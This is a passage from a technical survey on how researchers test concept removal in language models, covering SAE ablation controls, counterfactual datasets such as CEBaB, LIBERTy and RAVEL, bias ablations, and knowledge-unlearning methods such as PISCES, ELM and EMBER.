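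A short calculation shows why sparsity might favour such cues. In an SAE whose directions are at right angles, with an activity penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' sizes, the best activation for each latent is the input's extent along its direction minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a cue such as "wait" has an extent of 1, so its latent gets 0.8. The rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with an extent of 0.1 each. Its total length is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same as the cue's, but all 100 latents get zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they present as motivation for the experiments because real SAE training is more complicated.

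This strengthens the earlier concern that SCR, which also selects latents by comparing texts with and without a concept, mostly ablates latents for words. But the main experiments include no latent known to represent a concept, so we can't tell whether such an intensive search would find counterexamples for every latent. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents. A set of latents might then together represent the concept even though no single latent does.

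### Random ablations of matched size

Most latents are zero on any given token, so ablating 55 random ones may barely change the activations. Ablating an equal number of random latents is therefore a weak control for the size of an edit.

One way to improve a random-ablation control is to choose random latents that are about as active as the ones being tested. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 latents associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, and the rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When it instead ablated random latents that were active about as often and as strongly, the rate rose slightly, to 4.2%.

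*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the control to the size of the targeted edit, adding random latents to the control set until the vector they remove is about as long as the one the targeted latents remove. If five targeted latents remove a vector of length 10, the control might need 20 random latents to reach the same length.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that dividing an edit's effect by its size can reverse which of two groups of latents appears more important. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where the latent is most active, but this token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, and the token was the same in any two of them for only 13.9% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B. Comparisons should therefore use the same tokens for every SAE.

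An edit can have a much larger effect than ablating random latents and still not be specific. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word to look for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences. In GPT-2, ablating the candidate latents for subject–verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while random ablation changed it by −0.02. But ablating the candidates also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Hardy and Padó therefore required that ablation affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones stable, and have a stronger effect on the ungrammatical ones. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only one met all three criteria with statistical significance in GPT-2, and none did in the five other models.

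As in the SHIFT experiment, ablating random latents can't show whether words or concepts were removed. A better control is to ablate only the latents for single words and compare the result with ablating the full set. Hua's separate test of the embedding latents was a rough version of this.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides criteria for finding such latents. One word must fill at least 60% of a latent's 20 most activating tokens, and the second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest. In GPT-2 small, only 364 of 294,912 latents qualified, and 91% of those were in the first layer, so latents for one exact word, like the "himself" latent described earlier, seem rare in later layers. But the criteria would exclude a latent that responds to both "she" and "her", though it is just as closely tied to words.

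Ablating a word's latent may not remove the word. With one family of SAEs, the word's rank among the model's likely next tokens stayed within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98% of cases.

### Planted shortcuts and whole topics

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a test bed a known answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment. The table shows how far accuracy fell when a test review named the actor associated with the opposite sentiment.

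| Share of training reviews with the shortcut | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 points |
| 0.3% | 33 points |
| 1% | 72 points |

Researchers can set the strength of the shortcut, so they can check whether a removal method works on weak shortcuts as well as strong ones. But the name is the whole shortcut, so deleting the name removes the shortcut completely. The test therefore shows whether a method can find and remove a word, but not whether it would remove a concept.

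*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) varied the kind of shortcut. In one task, negative reviews were in capitals. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third task was to predict whether one sentence follows from another, with word overlap between the two as a natural shortcut. Singh trained one probe for the label and one for the shortcut, and measured their entanglement as the absolute cosine similarity of their weights.

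When 99% of the training examples had capitals, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on normal text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%. In a larger training run, the entanglement reached 0.28, so projecting out the shortcut's direction would remove 0.28², or 8%, of the squared length of the label probe's weights. A probe could easily detect the speaker prefix shortcut, but its entanglement was only about 0.01.

Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when the two directions align. The speaker prefix doesn't fit that conclusion well. Its entanglement was low, but Llama was still 30 points less accurate without the prefix than with it, twice the gap for word overlap. Low entanglement therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a shortcut. Penalising entanglement during training improved accuracy for capitals and word overlap, but all four reported gains are exactly 10.0 points and come from single runs, so the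 experiments need repeating.

A classifier can use a whole topic as a shortcut. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that learn to treat reviews about food as positive, even a complaint about soggy breading and dry meat. Deleting the word "food" would not remove the shortcut, and deleting every word about food would leave little of the review. To build a test, the researchers had GPT-4o label the topic of each film or business review. They trained on reviews of the topics that best predicted sentiment and tested on reviews of topics that were equally common in positive and negative reviews.

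The method improved the classifier's F1 score by about 10 points on film reviews and 2 on business reviews, which is evidence that the classifier relied less on topic. The topic may still be present, because the method trains a network to make an existing topic classifier uncertain while keeping enough information to rebuild the original activation. If the rebuilding worked perfectly, a new classifier could recover the topic from the rebuilt activation.

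### Concepts defined by word lists

Some test beds define a concept by a list of words. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) used lists of words that the model might produce next. For grammatical number, they paired verb forms such as "walks" and "walk". For restaurant reviews, they had ChatGPT list positive and negative adjectives and appended prompts such as "The food was" to each review. They then removed a direction with LEACE and measured how much information remained about which kind of word would follow.

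This is better than labelling a text by its own pronouns, because the model has to choose an adjective however the reviewer expresses disappointment.

Guerner and colleagues also deal with words that correlate with a concept. Suppose "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, with shares of 30% and 70%. Knowing which verb comes next is then enough to know its number, so even after a perfect removal of number, all 0.88 bits of information about it remain. They break the correlation by combining the number component from one context with the remaining components from another context chosen at random. By this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 large, 57% of that about grammatical gender in a French model, and 29 to 84% for the restaurant concepts.

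The word lists ignore context, so "good" counts as positive even after "not". The score also covers only the listed words, so a model could lose its preference between "delicious" and "bland" but still write "I sent it back". Fitting the removal on half of the listed words and testing it on the other half would reveal part of this problem, and scoring longer continuations would reveal more.

### When a concept may be only its words

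A small model may have no concept of gender beyond a set of associated words. If so, an edit that removes those words removes the whole concept, and it would be unfair to call the edit superficial.

The evidence so far doesn't settle this. In Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments, word form mattered less in deeper layers, but its contribution stayed above zero in every model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify tokens most easily in the earliest layers, and adds that words may still influence the activations after probes become worse at identifying them. A probe's failure to identify a word therefore doesn't prove that the model now represents meaning instead of the word.

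To test this objection for a particular model, we could train an embedding-only probe and a later-layer probe on one group of expressions, then test both on another group that shares no clue words with the first. The embedding-only probe may do better than chance, because words such as "mother" and "she" can have similar embeddings. If the later-layer probe does no better than the embedding-only probe, the objection holds for the information that this kind of probe can detect, and word deletion is a fair standard for that model. If the later-layer probe does better, the model has combined words into something more general, and a removal method should also be tested on that more general information.

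The results on misleadingly worded queries in *Structured but Silent* suggest the second outcome for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The question is still open for Pythia-70M, the model used in the original SHIFT experiment.

Phrases that differ only in word order provide an even cleaner test. "The bride's brother" refers to a man, and "the brother's bride" refers to a woman. Their average embeddings are identical, so no embedding-only probe can tell them apart. If a later-layer probe can do so for many new pairs, the model represents gender in a way that no list of words can capture.

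## Counterfactual texts and words that carry several attributes

Deleting words is a useful baseline only when some words express the concept and nothing else. In the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", "excellent" describes both the food and the decor, so deleting it to hide the quality of the food also hides that of the decor. "Paris" is a harder case because the name implies a country, a continent and a language.

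Some test beds pair each text with a counterfactual text that differs in one concept. Comparing a model's outputs on the two texts gives the concept's true effect on the model, which a removal method should reproduce. Other test beds change one attribute of a word in the model's internal representation and check that the word's other attributes stay the same. Both kinds measure how the model uses a concept, so neither shows whether a new probe could still recover it.

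### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham, D’Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them. Each rewrite had to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and nothing else. The worker made the aspect positive, made it negative, or left it out. Five workers then labelled every text and gave it a star rating. The result was 15,089 texts, which these simplified examples from the paper illustrate:

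| Text | Food | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | Positive | 4 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | Negative | 2 |
| Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | Not mentioned | 3 |

The effect of the change on a classifier's output is N(x') − N(x), where N(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the possible ratings of text x, and x' is the counterpart of x. This effect has to be computed from the classifier's output and not from the workers' ratings, because the two can differ. Going from bad to good service raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the ratings predicted by a fine-tuned BERT by 1.42.

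A removal method makes its own prediction of the effect, which is the classifier's output after the removal minus its output before. The error is the distance between the predicted and the true effect, averaged over all pairs. Here is an example with three ratings and invented probabilities:

| | Bad | Mixed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Counterpart that doesn't mention food | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
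| Original review after removing "food" from the activations | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The true effect is (0.10, 0.20, −0.30) and the predicted effect is (0.05, 0.10, −0.15). Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, so it is 0 here because the directions are the same. The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two effects, 0.19. The norm difference compares only their lengths, which round to 0.37 and 0.19, and is also 0.19 when computed from the unrounded lengths. An edit that removes half of the food's influence therefore gets a perfect cosine score but poor scores on the other two distances.

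This measure has an advantage over a simple drop in accuracy because an edit that damages the classifier in general would change its output too much or in the wrong direction, and both count as errors.

Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues compared estimate a concept's influence without removing it. INLP, which projects out directions, was an exception, and it could predict only what happens when a review stops mentioning an aspect. The best method overall was a simple baseline that doesn't edit the model. It finds another review whose predicted labels match those of the counterpart and uses the classifier's output on that review. On BERT, INLP tied with this baseline on cosine distance but not on the other two distances, so it moved the ratings in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount. The baseline had an advantage because, unlike INLP, it was given the change to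 predict.

The edited reviews are also imperfect. A majority of labellers judged that the edit achieved its goal in 99% of cases, but an edit can do that and still change other things. A random sample of pairs in the appendix to *CEBaB* includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The pair is supposed to differ only in ambiance, which is negative in the first review and unknown in the second, but "hated" and "loved" describe the whole visit. A method that removed only ambiance would correctly fail to predict most of the resulting change, and the error measure would penalize it for this. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which trains on these pairs, accurately calls them "approximate counterfactuals".

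### Texts generated from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the crowdworkers with a language model and specified in advance how each concept affects the others. They built three datasets: patients' posts about their symptoms, job applicants' personal statements, and interviews with nurses that a classifier uses to predict the risk of violence at work.

For the patients' posts, a program first picks migraine, sinusitis or influenza. It then uses equations to set seven symptoms to 0 (absent), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong). The equation for headache is

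H = round(0.7M + 0.4S + 0.3L + 0.3C + noise),

with the result limited to values from 0 to 2. M is 1 for migraine and S is 1 for sinusitis (both are otherwise 0), L is sensitivity to light and C is nasal congestion. Suppose a patient with migraine has L = 2 and C = 0, and the noise is 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. To create the counterpart without sensitivity to light, the program sets L to 0 and keeps the same noise. The sum is now 1.0, so the headache becomes mild as well.

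GPT-4o writes the post from the list of symptoms, an outline based on a real Reddit post, and a few invented facts about the patient's job, hobby and family. It writes the counterpart from the new list, the same outline and the same facts. In both cases it generates the most probable token at each step, so the same input always produces the same text.

In one published pair, the patient is a psychiatric technician who enjoys birdwatching. She has a strong fever and slight dizziness, headache, sensitivity to light and weakness. The counterpart omits only the weakness, which the original describes as feeling "slightly fatigued, more tired than usual".

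GPT-4o also changed much more. The counterpart has a new sentence about finding it fulfilling to help her patients. She now struggles to keep up with the "youthful energy" of her niece and nephew, which sounds like the weakness that the new text was supposed to leave out. Any of these differences could change a classifier's output. The effects that Toker and colleagues call exact are therefore exact for this particular way of generating text, but they include the effects of changes other than weakness.

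Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the personal statements. They also rated how plausibly the same person could have written both texts in a pair under different circumstances, and the average was 4.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. A plausible pair can still contain accidental differences.

GPT-4o's wording causes another problem for tests of concept removal. The prompts require it to mention every symptom or personal detail explicitly, so one applicant credits her work ethic to a "medium socioeconomic background", a phrase few people would use. In a nurse interview, the man is called James, but the woman in the counterpart is called only "Nurse". If such patterns are common, a method could score well by handling a few stock phrases, as with the pronouns in Bias in Bios. Deleting the sentence that states the concept would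 be a sensible baseline.

### Why LEACE was tested only on diseases

Toker and colleagues tested LEACE, which hides a concept from every linear probe, only on the patients' posts. They explain that erasure is well defined only when a concept can be absent. A patient can have no dizziness, so there is a counterfactual post without it to compare with the erased activations. But every nurse in the interviews is a man or a woman, and changing one to the other isn't the same as erasing gender. CEBaB avoids this problem because its reviews can leave an aspect out. Adding interviews that never reveal the nurse's gender would solve it for LIBERTy.

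They applied LEACE to three fine-tuned models, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5. The table averages each method's results over these three models:

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a fine-tuned model's activations | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Counterparts written by Gemini | 0.59 | 0.47 |
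| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The error distance is the average of the three distances used in CEBaB. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of each disease, and random answers would be right about half the time. The two matching methods resemble the baseline that performed best on CEBaB, except that they use the three most similar posts.

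Toker and colleagues found that LEACE was no better than guessing at ordering effects. But according to their description, they fitted LEACE to activations from each model's final layer and then applied it at the embedding layer. A direction that represents dizziness in the final layer has no particular meaning in the embeddings. If that description is accurate, the result provides very little evidence about how well LEACE works.

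A correct implementation would still have a subtler problem. LEACE moves the average activation of posts with a symptom, and of posts without it, to the overall average. If 40% of posts mention dizziness, a post that mentions it moves on average only 60% of the way towards the posts that don't. With a linear classifier, LEACE would then predict 60% of the true effect. Correlations between symptoms, like those between gender and profession, can make the predicted effect larger, because removing weakness also removes some of the evidence of fever. An edit could therefore make the symptom undetectable to linear probes and still do poorly on this test.

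Scores on CEBaB and LIBERTy also partly reflect who wrote the counterparts. Toker and colleagues note that counterparts written by a language model predicted effects better than matching did on CEBaB, but worse on LIBERTy. They suggest that language models imitate the way people edit texts, which helps when people wrote the reference texts. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), for example, scores methods on CEBaB with the human edit as the ground truth. LIBERTy may have the same weakness in another form, since Gemini, which wrote the counterparts tested there, could not know the equations or how GPT-4o would rewrite the rest of a post.

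### Changing one attribute of Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) swaps attributes instead of removing them, which avoids the question of what an absent concept looks like. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method has picked out part of Llama-2-7B's activations as representing a city's continent. To test it, researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the value of that part at the last token of "Tokyo". They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and insert the saved value at the last token of "Paris". The model should now answer "Asia". They make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

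The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts for which the answer stays the same, calculated for each other attribute and then averaged. The overall score is the average of the two. For example, if swapping the continent changes the answer to "Asia" in 80% of continent prompts, and the answer stays the same in 90% of language prompts and 50% of country prompts, the isolation score is 70% and the overall score is 75%.

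| Method | What it learns from | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | Text, then attribute labels to choose latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Results of swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Results of swaps, including other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

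DAS adjusts a set of directions until swapping them gives the other entity's answer. The multi-task version also trains them so that the swap leaves the answers about other attributes unchanged.

These scores are worse than they look because an edit that does nothing would score about 48% overall, the same as the SAE. The do-nothing edit's cause score would be about zero, but its isolation score would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on these prompts, about 95%. The adversarial probe, which comes from work on concept erasure, did little better. It finds directions whose removal makes an attribute undetectable to a linear probe, but the model may not use those directions to answer questions.

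Multi-task DAS clearly beat doing nothing, but it was trained to optimise almost exactly what the test measures. Its success on entities and prompts it had not seen shows that Llama-2-7B represents attributes in partly separable ways, but not that a method without such training could find them.

The SAE result is also old. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity, far less text than was used for the SAEs in SAEBench. The SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can change the model's answers even when the right latents are swapped.

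RAVEL also shows why tests should hold out words as well as texts. Linear probes on layer 7 activations identified almost every attribute perfectly when the prompts were new but the entities had appeared in their training data. On new entities, their accuracy was 78% for a city's country and only 1% for a laureate's birth year. The probes had evidently memorised which name goes with which year.

### Which attributes should stay the same?

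All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be fully separable in a model, and treat failures to separate them as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

It isn't clear that country and language should be separable. If an intervention moves Paris to Japan, a model that infers a city's language from its country would also change the language from French to Japanese. That is reasonable, but RAVEL would count it as a failure of isolation. The requirement is even stranger for continent, because a perfect score for "country" would require the model to place Paris in Japan and also in Europe.

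LIBERTy does the opposite, counting the changes that an edit causes in other attributes as part of its true effect. If removing sensitivity to light makes a headache milder, a method that leaves the headache unchanged makes an error. The same kind of edit could therefore score well on one test bed and badly on the other. Anyone using either design has to decide beforehand which attributes should change with the edited one. Scores for each pair of attributes, which Huang and colleagues show for cities, are more useful here than one average because readers can ignore the pairs that nobody should expect to separate.

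### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to bias. A language model may need to recognise that a name is typically a woman's, but it shouldn't assume that an engineer is a man. Shan and Mueller ablated SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B to see whether they could weaken that assumption without making the model worse at recognising the gender associated with a name.

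Each prompt lists eight words, and the model has to write a label after each one. The five tasks are to label names by race or by gender, and professions by race, by gender, or by the education they require. The data consist of 41 professions and 400 names, with 50 names for each combination of four races and two genders.

Shan and Mueller selected 100 latents per layer in several ways. For attribution, they chose the latents with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the answer. For correlation, they chose those whose activation correlates most strongly with a given label. They also tried the latents selected by both methods and those selected only by attribution. They set the chosen latents to zero at the last token of each name or profession.

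For names, they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c)/R(c)],

where P(c) is the share of answers with label c and R(c) is its share in the reference. The reference for race and gender gives every label an equal share. The published values seem to use logarithms to base 2, since some of them would otherwise exceed the maximum. A profession that always gets the label "male" then scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and one with an even split scores 0.

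| Latents ablated | Accuracy on names | Bias in professions (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender* | | |
| None | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| From the name task, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| *Race* | | |
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| From the name task, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| From the name task, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| From the name task, picked by both | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| From the profession task, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

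The best result for race is substantial, with 34% less bias and accuracy two points lower. The improvement for gender is very small, since a divergence of 0.686 corresponds to a 94:6 split between the two labels and 0.644 to a 93:7 split. Shan and Mueller report that most professions didn't change, while a few, such as cook and CEO, changed a lot.

The high accuracy on names is also hard to explain. The most successful race experiment removed the latents with the largest estimated effect on how the model labels names by race, yet removing up to 100 of them in each layer barely affected that task. Either the model has other ways to recognise race from names, or the estimates missed the latents that matter. Shan and Mueller describe latents that respond to things like numbers, technical terms and computer code, and interpret these as signs of formal language, which the model associates with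 competence and therefore with certain groups. But the prompts are rigidly formatted lists, so the latents could instead help the model follow the format.

#### Where the ablations failed

For education, the reference was US government statistics on workers' education levels, and ablation based on attribution made the bias 75.5% worse. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every occupation, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". Before the ablation, 75% of its answers for counsellors were "Master" and 25% were "Bachelor". Afterwards, 86% were "Bachelor" and 14% were "High school".

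Ablating the latents chosen by correlation lowered the education score by 30.7%, but the new answers aren't obviously better. For teachers, 12% of the answers were now "High school", which the model had not given before. A model can move closer to the workforce statistics by giving less sensible answers about what a job requires.

Word order also mattered. In a second version of the prompts, the model had to write the label before the name or profession, and the race ablations then clearly lowered accuracy on names and increased bias. Shan and Mueller list robustness to prompt format among the paper's contributions, but their own results for race contradict this. If the ablations had removed a general stereotype, moving the label should not have reversed their effect.

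Ablation also disturbed the output in other ways. Ablating the latents that attribution picked from the gender and profession task raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model, by 70.5%. In the race and profession category, only 73.6% of the labels were valid on average. Shan and Mueller discarded invalid answers before computing the bias, so any change in the score could partly reflect which answers were discarded.

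#### A check on ordinary sentences

They also tried the gender and profession latents on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of these, the pronoun's gender goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Winogender tests generalisation better than the lists do, because its sentences look nothing like the prompts used to choose the latents.

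| Latents ablated | All sentences | Sentences that go against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| Attribution | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Correlation | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Picked by both | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Picked only by attribution | 81.2% | 78.9% |

Shan and Mueller emphasise that attribution did best, but its lead of about one point amounts to only two or three sentences out of 240. More strikingly, every set of latents helped about equally. The sets in the last two rows share no latents, yet each raised accuracy on the difficult sentences by about nine points. In the profession lists, by contrast, ablating the latents that both methods picked slightly increased gender bias.

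One explanation is that the model spreads the stereotype over many latents, and that removing any large group of them weakens it. Another is that almost any ablation of this size makes the model rely less on the occupation. Ablating random latents that are about as active would help distinguish the two, but the comparison has no such control. Each name carries both race and gender, so one could also ablate the latents for race and test whether the model can still tell the gender of the same names, as in RAVEL.

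## Removing knowledge from models that generate text or images

So far the concept has mostly been a label such as gender, and the tests have measured whether a classifier could still use it. For models that generate text or images, the goal is to remove a body of knowledge, such as what a chatbot knows about guns or how an image generator draws a copyrighted character, and success depends on what the model produces. The edit usually has to be permanent, because anyone with a copy of the model can skip an edit to its activations. Most methods therefore change the weights.

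Words and concepts are just as easy to confuse here. A model that no longer writes "Hogwarts" may still know what happens there.

### Four measures

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, judge an erasure by four measures:

- Efficacy is how far accuracy falls on questions about the concept.
- Specificity here covers both near topics (*The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter) and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.
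- Coherence is how well the model still follows ordinary instructions, as graded by another language model.
- Robustness is how low accuracy stays after retraining on texts about the concept that don't contain the answers.

The last measure tests whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. If accuracy returns after retraining on texts that can't supply the answers, the answers were probably still in the weights. But training on texts about Hogwarts could also help a model guess better. Applying the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the concept would measure that effect.

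Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, check fluency on the erased topic itself. Their method, ELM, trains a model to write about the topic as a novice would:

P'(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η,

where P(x) is the original probability of the next token x, the other two are its probabilities when the prompt describes the author as a novice or an expert, and η sets the strength. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.4, which becomes 0.6 for an expert and 0.2 for a novice. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.13, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

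For smaller models, ELM also trains for fluency. Without fluency training, accuracy on biology questions in Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell to 27.6% instead of 29.7% (guessing gives 25%). This version would have scored better on efficacy alone, even though it wrote gibberish about the topic.

The fluency measure can also fail. Gandikota and colleagues use perplexity under a second language model, where lower is better, but repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict. A variant with random training targets scored 9.5, against 11.0 for the full method, although its published sample only repeats a nonsense word with a rising number.

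### Editing knowledge in the weights

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applies SAEs to weights instead of activations. It edits the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each position separately. An MLP's output is a sum Σ a_i v_i, where the vectors v_i are fixed weights and the numbers a_i depend on the input. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore also break down each v_i into latents.

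PISCES looks for latents whose directions make words related to the concept more or less likely, and a person checks the selection. It then sets those latents to negative values in the vectors where they are strong, rebuilds those vectors and puts them back into the model. It leaves the other vectors alone because rebuilding a vector adds a small error.

The researchers erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked 50 open questions per concept. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. RMU trains a model to have random activations on texts about the concept, and MEMIT edits individual facts.

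| Model and method | Concept | Near topics | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma-2-2B* | | | | |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| *Llama-3.1-8B* | | | | |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
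| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally until the retraining, which restores nearly everything that RMU had suppressed. PISCES does better, but the retraining still restores two-thirds of the original accuracy.

MEMIT looks as robust as PISCES on Gemma, but it halved the model's coherence score. A badly damaged model may be slow to learn anything, so a robustness score means little unless the model still works.

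ELM's results suggest that leakage tests can miss knowledge a model still holds. When Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes on Zephyr-7B after ELM, the probes recovered almost nothing about the erased topics at any layer. In the table's experiments, which used different models and topics, retraining brought back most or all of the knowledge.

PISCES depends on the SAE having suitable latents. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, remaining accuracy tended to be lower when the chosen latents matched the concept better (correlation of −0.72). Erasure worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium.

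### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

PISCES selects latents by the words they promote, and its main test requires the model to produce words. PISCES could therefore pass by blocking the words while leaving the knowledge in place. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* checked for this by asking each question twice, once open-ended and once with four possible answers.

With settings tuned on open questions, PISCES cut Llama's accuracy on open questions about eight concepts from 74.5% to 11.0%. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 76.0%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model kept

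(76.0 − 25)/(86.2 − 25) = 83%

of its above-chance accuracy. It could seldom give the answer but usually recognised it.

An older method for erasing Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B has the same weakness. Gandikota and colleagues found that it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 66.4% to only 58.6%, while ELM lowered it to 38.3%.

The choice of question format also affects tuning. Settings chosen on multiple-choice questions also worked on open ones, but settings chosen on open questions usually didn't work on multiple-choice ones. CRISP, which trains a model to suppress SAE latents that are active on the concept, left Llama with 38.3% accuracy on multiple-choice questions when tuned on that format and 61.0% when tuned on open questions. RMU was the exception, with about the same result either way.

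Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without the relevant knowledge. One published question asks which subgenus the SARS-CoV-2 virus belongs to, and the correct option, "Sarbecovirus", is the only one that begins like "SARS", so a model could answer correctly by matching letters. Testing a model that never learned the concept would show how many questions have such clues.

A score at chance level doesn't prove removal either, because a model that always picks the first option also scores about 25%. Across all 18 concepts, RMU lowered Llama's score to 22.8%, but retraining raised it to 70%.

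Open questions test specificity more strictly than multiple-choice questions do. After CRISP, Gemma kept 71% of its above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions about near topics, but only 51% of its accuracy on open ones. Its accuracy on open questions about the erased concepts fell to 2.1%, but some of that drop may reflect a general loss of ability to answer questions in the area rather than erasure of the concepts. A test with only one format will therefore overstate either a method's specificity or its erasure.

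### Knowledge in the embeddings

RMU, CRISP and PISCES leave the token embeddings unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* introduces EMBER, which edits the embeddings and can be combined with any of these methods.

EMBER starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, all from Wikipedia. It approximates the embedding of each token t in these sentences as a sum of shared directions,

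e_t ≈ Σ Y_it z_i,

where each direction z_i may be used for only 1% of the tokens. It keeps the directions that have at least twice as much weight, on average, on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes what each direction's tokens have in common, without being told the concept, and a second prompt asks whether the description fits. On average, fewer than three directions per concept remain. EMBER subtracts δ times their contribution from the embeddings of the relevant tokens, which number at most 86 in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

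Llama originally answered 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly across all 18 concepts. After erasure and retraining, its accuracy was 70% with RMU alone and 47% with RMU and EMBER. For CRISP, adding EMBER reduced accuracy after retraining from 76% to 52%. Corrected for guessing, the model regained 76% of its original accuracy with RMU alone and 37% with RMU and EMBER. The most durable combination was EMBER with SNMF, which edits MLP weights directly, and that model scored 35% after retraining.

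A smaller run with five concepts and five random seeds also tested EMBER and SNMF separately. The table shows Llama's multiple-choice accuracy after erasure and then after retraining.

| Other method | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.8% → 52.6% |
| RMU | 23.0% → 67.9% | 22.7% → 44.8% |
| CRISP | 32.6% → 74.2% | 26.1% → 50.2% |
| SNMF | 45.0% → 54.2% | 31.9% → 40.8% |

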